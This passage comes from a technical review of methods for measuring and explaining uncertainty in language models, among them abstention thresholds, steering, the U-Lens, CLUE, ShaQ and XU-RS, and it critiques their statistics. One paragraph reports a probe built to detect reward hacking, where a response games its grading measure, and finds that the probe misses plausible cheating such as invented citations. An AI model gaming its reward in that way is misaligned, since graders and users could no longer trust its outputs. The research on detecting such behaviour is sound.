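Each measure improves the prediction when added to the other, so the stated rating contains information that the token probability doesn't. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the rating reflects a separate evaluation of the answer, and that models may be able to detect errors beyond what their token probabilities show.

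The first suggestion fits the data, but the second needs different evidence. To show error detection, the stated ratings would have to improve predictions of when the model is wrong, whereas these results concern predictions of when it declines to answer. Some names or topics might also make a model cautious whether or not it knows the answer, which would lower its rating and make it more likely to decline. The controls don't rule this out. The measure of wording captures 23% of the variation in the questions' numerical representations, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 320 of the 1,000 questions.

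If a model's decision to decline depends partly on a signal that has little to do with whether its answer would be right, declining will be an inefficient way to avoid errors. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 5.4 points higher than when it had to answer everything.

### Following an instructed threshold

The fourth phase resembles the test that Kalai and colleagues proposed. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, although Gemma did so reliably only after the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and chose the one that worked best at the 100% threshold.

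None of the models simply compared its confidence with the threshold. For GPT-4o, the threshold *T* at which it was equally likely to answer and to decline was roughly

$$T = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6,$$

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives 46%, so GPT-4o often declined questions that it should have answered under the instructions. Raising the threshold by 10 points increased its accuracy on answered questions by only about 1.1 points.

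Kumaran and colleagues report that DeepSeek came close to the ideal, with a threshold of about 76% at a confidence of 80%. The 76% figure applies to the hardest questions, which have a difficulty score of zero. At average difficulty, the published coefficients give a threshold of about 96%, so DeepSeek answered when it should have declined.

The researchers also conclude that instructions change only the decision rule, not the model's confidence. But they measured confidence in the first phase, before the model had seen any threshold, so the instructions couldn't have affected it. When they measured it in the fourth phase, the threshold had already affected it.

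### How much of the steering effect is built in

Steering provides the causal evidence. The researchers gave Gemma questions with the option to decline and calculated a margin for each, the probability of the leading answer minus the probability of declining. They took 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions, all answered correctly, and computed a steering direction by subtracting the low group's average hidden state from the high group's. They scaled this direction to 3% of the hidden state's length, multiplied it by up to 2, and added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state on 500 other questions.

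Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The direction may have been defined partly by the behavior it was supposed to explain. The average probability of declining was 0.12 in the high group and 0.27 in the low group, so the direction may encode a tendency to choose option 5 as well as confidence in the answer. If so, adding it would change how often Gemma declines even if confidence had no influence on the decision.

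Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to see how steering worked. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They considered two such variables:

- the change in the margin between the leading answer and declining
- the change in policy, meaning how likely the model is to decline when the leading answer has a given probability

Steering changed the margin by 0.11 per unit of strength, and each unit of margin changed the log-odds of declining by −5.15. The effect through the margin was therefore −0.55, or 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The policy variable accounted for 26%, and a direct effect of −0.32, or 39%, remained. These percentages add up to 132%, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear regression.

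The 67% is weak evidence that confidence causes the decision. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it declined exactly when the margin (the leading answer's probability minus the probability of declining) was negative. The analysis therefore measures how much of the change in the decision passes through the margin, which already determines the decision. On average, the leading answer started at 0.37 and declining at 0.25, a margin of 0.12. Steering at a strength of −2 lowers that margin by about 0.22, to about −0.10, so Gemma would decline the average question.

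The analysis also can't separate confidence in the answer from a tendency to choose option 5, because the five probabilities add up to 1. If steering only doubled the weight of option 5, its probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, and that of the leading answer would fall from 0.37 to 0.30. The analysis would count this as a loss of confidence, even though the relative probabilities of the other four answers had not changed.

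The analysis shows that steering mostly changed the probabilities of the options and had less effect on how likely the model was to decline at a given answer probability. A better test would take the direction from the first phase, which has no option to decline, and check whether steering with it changes the relative probabilities of the four answers.

In the first phase, probes on Gemma's hidden state at the last token before the answer predicted 58% of the variance in the token-based confidence and 39% of the variance in the stated rating, which Gemma gave later, in a separate request. So the hidden state contains information about both kinds of confidence even when the model can't decline. But a probe for whether the answer was right had an AUROC of only 0.59.

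The hidden state also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures. Something other than measured confidence therefore seems to influence whether Gemma declines, but the researchers couldn't identify what information in the hidden state made the prediction possible.

### The Jacobian lens

A single confidence direction doesn't show why a model is unsure. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to read several kinds of uncertainty from the hidden state. Their method relies on the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026.

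The logit lens described earlier decodes a middle layer as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens instead estimates what those layers do on average. For layer ℓ and the final layer *L*, it uses the matrix

$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The derivative measures how much a small change to the hidden state of token *t* at layer ℓ changes the final hidden state of token *t*′. The average is over ordinary texts, with *t*′ being either *t* itself or a later token. About 100 texts are enough, and the model needs no training.

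The same matrix works in reverse. For any word *a* in the vocabulary, it gives a direction in the middle layer,

$$g_{\ell,a} = \bar{J}_\ell^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_U^{\top} e_a,$$

where *W*_U is the matrix that turns final hidden states into token scores, γ contains the scaling factors applied just before it, and *e*_a selects the word. Moving the hidden state in this direction tends to make the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. Because the matrix is an average, it can be inaccurate for any particular text.

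### From words of doubt to a score

Braun and colleagues start with two published word lists, one of 61 words that express doubt and one of 348 that express certainty. A separate language model sorts both lists into four categories by comparing each word with a short definition. The researchers keep only words that form a single token.

| Category | Examples of doubt words | Examples of certainty words |
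|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | ambiguous, unclear, bizarre | doubtless, clarifying, transpired |
| Incompleteness | unknown, undetermined, mystery | unquestionably, complete, exempted |
| Conflicting evidence | contradictory, inconclusive, paradoxical | conclusive, unambiguously, yep |
| General uncertainty | doubtful, dubious, unreliable | decisively, affirming, dignified |

For each category, the researchers average the directions of the doubt words and subtract the average for the certainty words, which removes what the two groups have in common. They then make the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another and call the space these directions span the U-Space.

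Next, the method projects the hidden state of each token onto the four directions, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. It rescales the four results to a vector *a* of length 1 and passes each through a function that keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones toward zero. The length of the resulting vector is the cone alignment:

$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \ln^2\!\left(1 + e^{2a_c}\right)}.$$

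It ranges from about 0.63, when the hidden state points away from all four directions equally, to 2.63, when it points toward all of them equally. The function prevents a strongly negative value in one category from cancelling a positive value in another.

The final score, the U-Lens, applies to reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It multiplies the mean entropy of the next-token probabilities over all reasoning tokens by the cone alignment at the end of the reasoning, which measures how far the hidden state leans toward words of doubt.

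The rescaling removes the overall strength of the projection, so a hidden state with very little doubt can get the same alignment as one with a lot. The token-by-token map has the same limitation. It shows each category's share at every token, but as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, these shares don't indicate how much uncertainty there is. Even a token that expresses no doubt gets a share of each category.

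### Answer length as a confidence signal

Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. In Braun and colleagues' tests, the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. Token count is therefore a simple confidence score, and any other score may work partly because it correlates with length.

The researchers tested this with Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, which have about 24 to 31 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, difficult mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia. To control for response length, they sorted the responses by length into ten groups and measured AUROC within each group. The table gives averages over the three models.

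| Score | AUROC | AUROC at similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Five passes, four with altered weights (TokUR) | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Cone alignment alone | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

When length isn't controlled for, counting tokens does better than semantic entropy, which requires ten full responses. The U-Lens has the highest average but isn't the best method for every model. Its AUROC on Magistral is 0.657, compared with 0.678 for token count, and TokUR does better on Gemma. Among responses of similar length, the U-Lens beats the best alternative on all three models, by 0.019 to 0.047.

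Which column matters depends on the purpose. Length is easy to measure, so a developer who only wants to know which answers to check has no reason to discard it. Controlling for length tests whether the hidden state contains information beyond length, and the U-Lens passes that test. For practical use, the most informative comparison would be how well each score works when combined with length.

Braun and colleagues also changed the length directly by inserting up to 20,000 tokens of counting into Gemma 4's reasoning before it answered 24 simple questions, such as the color of snow. The answers stayed the same. Scores summed over tokens kept rising, while averaged scores fell toward the low value typical of counting. Cone alignment changed modestly and then levelled off. But the complete U-Lens score includes mean entropy, one of the averages that padding lowers, so irrelevant text could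 still reduce the score.

The U-Lens detects more than words of doubt. Counting these words in the reasoning gave an AUROC of at most 0.586 at similar lengths. On the 77% of Gemma's responses that contained none of them, the U-Lens did as well as on the full set.

### Trained probes on unfamiliar tasks

The U-Lens needs no questions with known answers. To see what such questions would add, Braun and colleagues trained several probes, including a linear one, on the same models, using 256 labelled responses for training and another 256 to choose the settings.

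| Model | Probe on the benchmark used for training | Probe on other benchmarks | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.771 | 0.591 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.756 | 0.616 | 0.710 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.720 | 0.635 | 0.683 |

The trained probe is clearly better than the fixed directions when it is trained on labelled questions from the task it will be used on. On other tasks, it loses most of its advantage over guessing and does worse than the fixed directions. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar drop between trivia and story completion. Probes probably transfer poorly because they learn which subjects or question types the model gets wrong on the training benchmark, as in the chemistry example.

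A simpler probe, which uses only the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers, generalized better. On new benchmarks, its AUROC at similar lengths was between 0.624 and 0.673, below the U-Lens for all three models. The probe's figures come from a single run, while those for the U-Lens are averages over three.

### Whether an "ambiguous" direction detects ambiguity

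Braun and colleagues say the U-Lens shows why a model is unsure. If the hidden state leans toward the direction built from "ambiguous", "unclear" and similar words, the method labels the uncertainty as ambiguity. The label could help a user decide what to do next, but only if it identifies the real cause.

The best evidence for the labels comes from 12 pairs of prompts per category. The prompts in each pair are almost identical, and neither contains words expressing doubt. In one pair, both prompts describe a morning van that holds 40 crates and an evening van that holds 64. One prompt says "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, while the other names the morning van. The researchers averaged the difference in hidden states over the pairs and decoded it with the Jacobian lens. On Qwen3.5, "ambiguous" ranked second of 248,320 tokens and "ambiguity" fifth. Prompts with conflicting sources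 yielded "controversial" and "contentious", and prompts with missing information yielded words for "cannot" in several languages.

So the model represents these situations differently, and in terms that people can recognise, but the categories overlap a good deal. The cosine similarities between the directions for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence were between 0.51 and 0.65, where 1 means identical directions. The direction for general uncertainty came from prompts with implausible claims, such as a kitten that weighs 9 kilograms, and its top words included "weird" and "prank".

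These tests show that ambiguity can move the hidden state toward "ambiguous". But identifying the cause of doubt requires movement toward "ambiguous" to reliably indicate ambiguity, and other things could produce the same movement. The state might move that way because the model is processing an ambiguous poem, even if its confidence in its answer is high. The category's word list also includes "bizarre" and "unexpected", which describe surprise more than ambiguity. The benchmark results can't settle this, because the final score combines all four categories and the researchers compared it only with whether the answer was right.

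Another experiment in the same paper shows that a direction can measure something other than what its label names. Braun and colleagues built a direction to detect reward hacking, in which a response games the measure used to grade it. The direction separated such responses from honest ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90. But the words behind it were words like "joke", "fake" and "bizarre", and it worked worst on cheating that looked normal, such as plausible invented citations. The researchers conclude that it detects absurdity and pretence rather than an intent to cheat.

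The researchers also steered the models by adding one of the four directions to the hidden states of the prompt or of part of the reasoning. This could make a model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. In one example, adding the ambiguity direction to part of a model's reasoning made the model doubt that part. The directions therefore affect behavior, but some of this effect again comes from how they were made. The researchers constructed the directions to make words of doubt more likely, and a model that writes such words will appear to hesitate.

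A stronger test would change the cause of the uncertainty, for example by removing the ambiguity from a question and checking whether the ambiguity value falls while the other three stay about the same. Goloburda and colleagues' sets of related questions would suit this test because they match clear questions with versions that lack necessary context. Even if the labels passed this test, a developer would have to turn them into an explanation that users can act on.

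### Probes and confident errors

These methods can succeed even though Huang and colleagues found that confident wrong answers become the top-ranked token at about the same late layer as right answers. The logit lens they used shows only which token ranks highest, and a hidden state can contain a slight signal of doubt without any word of doubt ranking near the top.

When Braun and colleagues decoded Gemma's hidden state at the end of its reasoning, a doubt word appeared among the top 100 tokens in only 10% of responses. Among responses of similar length, using such a word as a warning of error gave an AUROC of 0.548, compared with 0.663 for the cone alignment of the same hidden states. Huang and colleagues' middle-layer classifier also detected some confident errors. The hidden states therefore contain some early information about errors, but it doesn't appear as a competing answer.

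It is unclear whether the U-Lens would catch confident errors. Its published results cover all answers, and multiplying cone alignment by mean entropy could make confident errors harder to detect. Cone alignment can vary by a factor of only about 4.2, so a response with a fifth of another's mean entropy always gets a lower uncertainty score, however strongly its hidden state indicates uncertainty. A confident error would therefore get a low score if entropy was also low during the model's reasoning. Cone alignment alone doesn't have this problem, and testing it on answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more would show whether it can find the errors that token probabilities miss.

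## Explaining why a model is unsure

The U-Lens sorts a model's uncertainty into four kinds, including uncertainty caused by conflicting evidence. A user who learns that the evidence conflicts still has to find the conflict. Other methods trace uncertainty to particular passages, phrases or words in the input.

### Explaining a doubtful verdict

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method for fact-checking. A language model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE adds a written explanation of how sure the model is.

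Suppose the claim is that vitamin D prevents COVID-19. A survey found fewer infections among people who took vitamin D, but a clinical trial found no difference. CLUE processes this input in four steps.

The method first computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts. If the model gives "refutes" 0.45, "supports" 0.40 and "neutral" 0.15, the entropy is 1.01 nats, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three verdicts.

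Next, CLUE finds related spans of text. It takes the last-layer attention head that matters most to the verdict and measures how strongly each token in one text attends to each token in another. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked tokens, and neighboring tokens in a group form a span. This produces a list of span pairs, such as "prevents" in the claim and "no difference" in the trial, each with an importance score. CLUE does this for each pair of texts among the claim, the survey and the trial.

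A separate model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

Finally, the fact-checking model states its verdict and explains how the three most important pairs affect its certainty. One version of CLUE puts the pairs in the prompt. The other also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the attention to every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01, then rescales all the weights so they sum to 1. Spans that had 20% of a head's attention would then get 96%. Sun and colleagues chose the heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how much the entropy changed.

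For the vitamin D claim, a good explanation would be that the model leans toward "refutes" but is unsure because the survey and the trial have conflicting results. The user then knows which two studies to compare. The extra steps add about 2 seconds to the model's usual 15, but they require access to its weights.

### Testing explanations with inserted words

A sensible explanation may still be unfaithful, because the conflict it names may have had no effect on the entropy. Sun and colleagues test for this by inserting a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb. They record how much the entropy changes, in either direction, and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when it changes the entropy substantially than when it has little effect.

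The test score is the correlation between the two records:

$$r = \frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\Delta u}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta u)}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Here Δ*u* is the absolute change in entropy, and *p* is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. An older version of the test instead measured how far the verdict probabilities moved. The two measures can differ sharply. For example, if the probabilities go from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the verdict changes but the entropy stays the same.

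The researchers used 600 claims from each of two datasets: HealthVer, which pairs health claims with scientific evidence, and DRUID, which pairs claims from real fact-checks with passages from the web. They made 12 altered versions of each claim and its evidence. For the baseline, they prompted the model to find the relevant agreements and conflicts by itself. Each cell gives the correlation for HealthVer, then for DRUID.

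| Model | Plain prompting | CLUE, spans in the prompt | CLUE, with steered attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | −0.028, −0.080 | 0.006, 0.089 | 0.033, 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | −0.100, −0.130 | 0.005, 0.014 | 0.020, 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | −0.105, −0.120 | 0.007, 0.043 | 0.021, 0.098 |

Plain prompting had a negative correlation in all six settings, so its explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. CLUE's correlations were positive, but the highest, 0.102, accounts for only about 1% of the variation. On HealthVer, the best result accounts for about 0.1%.

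Sun and colleagues treat each 0.01 of correlation as one percentage point in the chance that an explanation mentions an influential word. By that rule, a correlation of 0.10 could mean that explanations mention 55% of the influential words and 45% of the others. The rule only works if explanations mention about half of all inserted words. If they mention only one in twenty, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of about four percentage points.

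The significance tests treat all 7,200 altered inputs in a dataset as independent, although they come in sets of 12 that share a claim. If each set carried no more information than a single input, a correlation would need to reach about 0.08 to be significant at the 5% level. The steered results on DRUID would still be significant, but none of CLUE's results on HealthVer would be.

The test also counts only the inserted word itself, not a paraphrase. It ignores the direction of the change, so an explanation gets full credit for naming a word that made the model more sure, even if it presents that word as a reason for the model's doubt. Different tests may also disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes CLUE, reports that training a model's step-by-step reasoning to do better on one test of faithfulness often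 didn't improve its results on others.

Plain prompting sometimes scores above zero. With three pieces of evidence per claim, Qwen2.5 scored 0.08 on HealthVer with plain prompting and 0.13 with steered CLUE. With two pieces of evidence, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.12 with plain prompting and 0.18 with steered CLUE. CLUE still helped, but its advantage was about as large as on HealthVer with Qwen2.5 and much smaller than for the other two models in the table.

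### Missing spans and divided raters

In the main experiments, the explanations mentioned at most 44% of the span pairs that CLUE had supplied. Qwen2.5 reached that figure on HealthVer with steered attention, but 53% of the pairs in those explanations were its own additions. The reasoning model mentioned 67% of the supplied pairs, but 64% of the pairs it mentioned were additions.

Some of the supplied pairs were also poor. Sun and colleagues checked 150 of them by hand and found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague span, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of those mistakes reached the final explanation. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 lowered the best correlation from 0.102 to 0.076.

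Twelve people then ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims: one from plain prompting and one from each version of CLUE. CLUE reportedly came first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion and dataset, compared with 24% to 34% for plain prompting. These figures seem to combine CLUE's two versions, in which case random ranking would put CLUE first about 67% of the time.

On overall quality, CLUE's 68% is therefore no better than chance. It did somewhat better on helpfulness, at 73%, and on avoiding redundant information, at 76%. The average ranks for overall quality also differed little, at 1.97 for plain prompting and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE (lower is better).

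The raters also agreed little with one another. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was below 0.16 in 18 of 20 comparisons. With so few raters and so little agreement, the study only weakly supports the claim that people prefer CLUE's explanations.

### Dividing uncertainty among ambiguous phrases

CLUE describes conflicts but doesn't measure how much each one contributes to the entropy. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) measures this contribution for ambiguous phrases in a question. Its method, ShaQ, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

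ShaQ treats each ambiguous phrase as a player. For a set *A* of phrases, the winnings are the amount by which clarifying those phrases reduces the entropy of the answer *Y*, on average over their possible readings *c*:

$$v(A) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c_A}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, c_A)\bigr].$$

With *n* phrases, the share of phrase *k* is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{k\}) - v(A)\bigr],$$

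where *N* is the set of all *n* phrases. This is the extra reduction from clarifying phrase *k*, averaged over every order in which someone could clarify the phrases.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a text says that "the man in the suit" walks into "the bank", and a model is asked whether he wanted to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. If the four combinations are equally likely, and the model answers "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution, "yes" has a probability of 1/4.

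| Phrases clarified | Average entropy left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 bits | 0 |
| "the man in the suit" | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| "the bank" | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| Both | 0 | 0.811 |

Clarifying the man reduces the entropy by 0.311 bits if done before clarifying the bank, and by 0.500 bits if done after. The man's share is the average of these two reductions, about 0.406 bits. The bank's share is the same, and together they account for the full 0.811 bits.

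A simpler approach would measure only the uncertainty each phrase adds once all the others are clear. That would give each phrase 0.500 bits, or 1 bit in total, which is more uncertainty than the question had. The Shapley rule also gives zero to any phrase whose readings never change the answer, so it can correct for phrases that were not ambiguous.

One language model finds the ambiguous phrases in a question and writes three readings of each. A model then answers the question five times for every combination of readings, and another groups the answers by meaning. A question with two ambiguous phrases requires 45 answers, and one with three requires 135. The procedure works through an ordinary chat interface.

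ShaQ writes the readings of each phrase separately and gives all combinations equal weight, including implausible ones such as a robber at a riverbank. Without that combination, "yes" would have a probability of 1/3 and the total would be 0.918 bits instead of 0.811. Lee and colleagues suggest that future work filter out inconsistent combinations.

ShaQ's total can help separate ambiguous inputs from clear ones. On AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.658 with GPT-4, compared with 0.609 for the best existing method. On 150 sentence pairs from AmbiEnt, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.777, compared with 0.593 for the best existing method. But with GPT-5.4 mini on AmbigQA, a method that scores the question as a whole did slightly better than ShaQ, at 0.646 compared with 0.636.

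These results support the total score but not how it is divided among phrases, because neither benchmark marks which phrases are ambiguous. As an indirect test, Lee and colleagues had a language model play the user and rewrite ambiguous questions after seeing the uncertainty scores. With ShaQ's scores for each phrase, the average entropy fell from 0.375 to 0.337 and the rewrites changed 5.5 words. With a single semantic entropy score, it fell to 0.342 and the rewrites changed 6.5 words. The phrase scores therefore reduced the editing by about one word and made little difference to the entropy. Lower entropy also doesn't show that the new question is the one the user meant to ask.

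ShaQ also picked out plausible phrases in staged medical interviews. In one, it flagged the words "pretty dark" in a patient's description of their phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether there was blood in it. The researchers present such cases as examples and don't report how often the flags were useful.

### Tracing the width of a probability interval

ShaQ measures uncertainty that a clearer question would remove. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) try to explain uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. They use a classifier that can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them.

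For a medical question with four options, the classifier might give 0.1 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to "B or C". The probability of C is then between 0.1 and 0.9. The width of this interval, 0.8, represents the classifier's lack of information about C. A conventional classifier would have to divide the 0.8 between B and C, so it would give a single probability for C instead of an interval.

XU-RS assigns the width to tokens by comparing the question with reference prompts, which are other questions. It moves the numerical representation of the tokens gradually from a reference *B* to the actual question *X* and measures how the width *W* responds along the way:

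$$\mathbb{E}_{B,\alpha}\bigl[(X - B)\odot \nabla W\bigl(B + \alpha(X - B)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The fraction α runs from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. If the width is 0.6 for the question and averages 0.2 across the references, the contributions should add up to 0.4.

Achara and colleagues adapted two models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B, and tested XU-RS on 100 medical exam questions with each. In SmolLM3, setting the top-ranked token's representation to zero changed the width by 0.038 more than doing the same to a random token. In Llama, the difference was 0.045. The ranking therefore finds tokens that affect the width, though the effects are small on a scale from 0 to 1. The test doesn't show that those tokens are medically relevant.

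The choice of reference can change which difference the contributions account for. In one invented patient case, adding a decisive test result lowered the width by 0.479. To compare the prompts with and without the result, the researchers had to align their tokens and fill the gaps, which altered the reference and turned the drop into a rise of 0.003. The contributions added up almost exactly to this rise, so they passed the numerical check but did not account for the drop of interest. The same preparation shifted the difference by 0.20 to 0.54 in all four cases tested.

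The classifier must also correct its raw outputs to form valid probabilities, which can mislead readers of the explanation. Suppose the raw values are 0.6 for "B or C" and 0.6 for A. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives C a width of 0.5. If the raw value for A rises to 0.9, C's width falls to 0.4, although the raw value for "B or C" is the same. A token may therefore rank highly because it affects the evidence for a different answer. This kind of rescaling occurred on at least 95% of test questions.

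### When the score itself is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they explain the score, while a user wants to know why an answer might be wrong. If the score is a poor guide to errors, even a faithful explanation of it doesn't give the user that reason.

XU-RS illustrates the problem. Interval width separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.634 for SmolLM3 and 0.598 for Llama, while the probability of the chosen answer did better, at 0.680 and 0.671. Achara and colleagues also show that answer probabilities don't determine the width. A classifier that assigns 0.25 to each of four options has a width of zero for every option. A classifier that assigns all its mass to the group of all four has a width of 1, but dividing that mass equally among the options gives the same four probabilities.

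CLUE faces the same objection because it takes its entropy from assistant models, which tend to be overconfident, and Sun and colleagues don't test whether that entropy is calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to its verdict and 0.02 and 0.01 to the alternatives. The entropy is 0.15 nats, and a faithful explanation would give the reasons the model is nearly certain. If calibrated probabilities would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy should be 0.90 nats, and the user needs an explanation of why the verdict is uncertain.

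Temperature scaling could correct part of this. It would not change which spans CLUE chooses, because CLUE selects them using the model's internal attention, but it would change how much each inserted word moves the entropy. The faithfulness test would have to be rerun on the corrected scores.

This problem affects ShaQ less, because it is designed to find ambiguity, not to predict errors. But ShaQ also has the weakness that Nahum and colleagues describe. If the model defaults to one answer for every reading, each phrase's share is zero.

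Defenders of such explanations can reply that the user still learns which conflict to check. The survey and the trial on vitamin D disagree regardless of whether the model's entropy is 0.15 or 1.01, and anyone can confirm this by reading them. To help the user in this way, the explanation has to identify a real disagreement, and the entropy value matters much less.

This argument supports CLUE well as a guide to the evidence, but less well as an explanation of uncertainty. A program could look for disagreements between the passages without examining the fact-checking model, so researchers would have to compare CLUE with such a program to show that the model's attention adds something. In a later user study that Sun describes, participants relied mainly on the evidence itself and didn't find explanations of uncertainty significantly more useful than explanations of the verdict.

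The reply also covers only doubt that comes from a visible conflict between passages. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model may instead be unsure because the evidence is insufficient, it lacks background knowledge, or the evidence contradicts what it learned in training. No pair of passages would reveal these causes, so an explanation that must always cite three pairs could direct the user to passages that didn't cause the doubt.

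A miscalibrated score can also keep the user from looking for a conflict. Someone who sees "97% certain" may accept the verdict without reading further. A fact-checking system could reduce this risk by showing disagreements between passages even when the entropy is low.

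## How certain the explanation itself is

CLUE, ShaQ and XU-RS explain why a model is unsure of its answer. But an assistant generates explanations token by token, as it does answers, and they can also be wrong or misleading. Researchers have tried to measure how much confidence an explanation deserves by asking the model, checking whether repeated explanations agree, and comparing explanations with words that people consider essential.

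### Asking the model and asking again

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) examines explanations in which the model either lists the words in the question that mattered most to its answer or reasons step by step. The researchers tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv contain mathematics word problems, StrategyQA contains questions that require several steps of inference, and Sports Understanding involves judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

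When asked, the models reported an average confidence of 94.46% in their explanations. Most of the scores were too close to 100% to be useful for deciding which explanations to trust.

The researchers then measured how much the explanations changed. In one test, the model explained its answers to ten paraphrases of the question. In the other, it explained its answer to the original question five times at temperature 1. For lists of words, agreement between two explanations is the share of the top three words that keep the same rank. For step-by-step reasoning, it is the share of all steps, counted across both explanations, that have a match in the other explanation. If one explanation has three steps and the other has two, and four of the five have a match, the agreement is 0.8.

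Tanneru and colleagues measured the faithfulness of step-by-step reasoning with a test called early answering. They cut the reasoning off after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and each time had the model answer from the steps it still had. If the model already gives its final answer after one step, the later steps probably didn't produce it.

With InstructGPT, explanations tended to be more faithful on benchmarks where they agreed more with each other. For step-by-step reasoning, this held for four of the five benchmarks. But the comparison uses one average per benchmark, so it doesn't show that agreement can identify an individual unfaithful explanation.

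The researchers also report that explanations of right answers agreed more than explanations of wrong ones, but their significance tests only weakly support this. The difference was significant at the 5% level in only 4 of 20 comparisons, all with InstructGPT, and went in the other direction in 6.

### Turning an explanation into a graph

Two explanations can use similar sentences but connect them differently. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, therefore represent each explanation as a graph, which they build with three prompts:

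1. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to settle in order to answer the main question.
2. It answers each sub-question briefly.
3. It connects these answers into a path from the question to the conclusion, after seeing some worked examples.

The answers become the nodes of the graph, and the sub-questions label the links between them. The program repeats the procedure several times for the same question and compares the resulting graphs.

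To compare two graphs, a program first converts the text of every node and link into a vector *h*. It then pairs up the nodes, and separately the links, so that the total cost is as low as possible. For nodes, the costs are

$$c_{\text{pair}}(u,v) = 1-\cos(h_u,h_v), \qquad c_{\text{unpaired}}(u) = 1-\frac{1}{|V|-1}\sum_{w\neq u}\cos(h_u,h_w),$$

where |*V*| is the number of nodes in the graph that contains *u*. Pairing two nodes costs little if their texts are similar. Leaving a node unpaired costs little if it resembles the rest of its own graph, because removing it then loses little information. The costs for links have the same form.

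One of the questions Da and colleagues use is what season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. Suppose two runs both conclude that it is winter:

| | Steps before the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Run 1 | Australia is in the Southern Hemisphere. Canada is in the Northern Hemisphere. They are therefore in opposite hemispheres. Opposite hemispheres have opposite seasons. |
| Run 2 | Australia and Canada are in opposite hemispheres. When one hemisphere has summer, the other has winter. |

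The last two steps of run 1 match the steps of run 2 and add perhaps 0.05 and 0.10 to the distance between the runs. The first two steps have no match and might add 0.30 each. If the sub-questions behind the matched steps are identical and the two unmatched sub-questions add 0.40 each, the distance is 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.55. Semantic entropy would be zero here because the answers agree.

The final score is the variance of the distances between all pairs of runs. Da and colleagues interpret high variance as a sign that the model reasons inconsistently about the question.

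### Problems with the distance and the variance

The example also shows that distance between explanations doesn't necessarily indicate doubt. Run 2 only leaves out two steps that most readers would take for granted. It contains no mistakes and doesn't contradict run 1.

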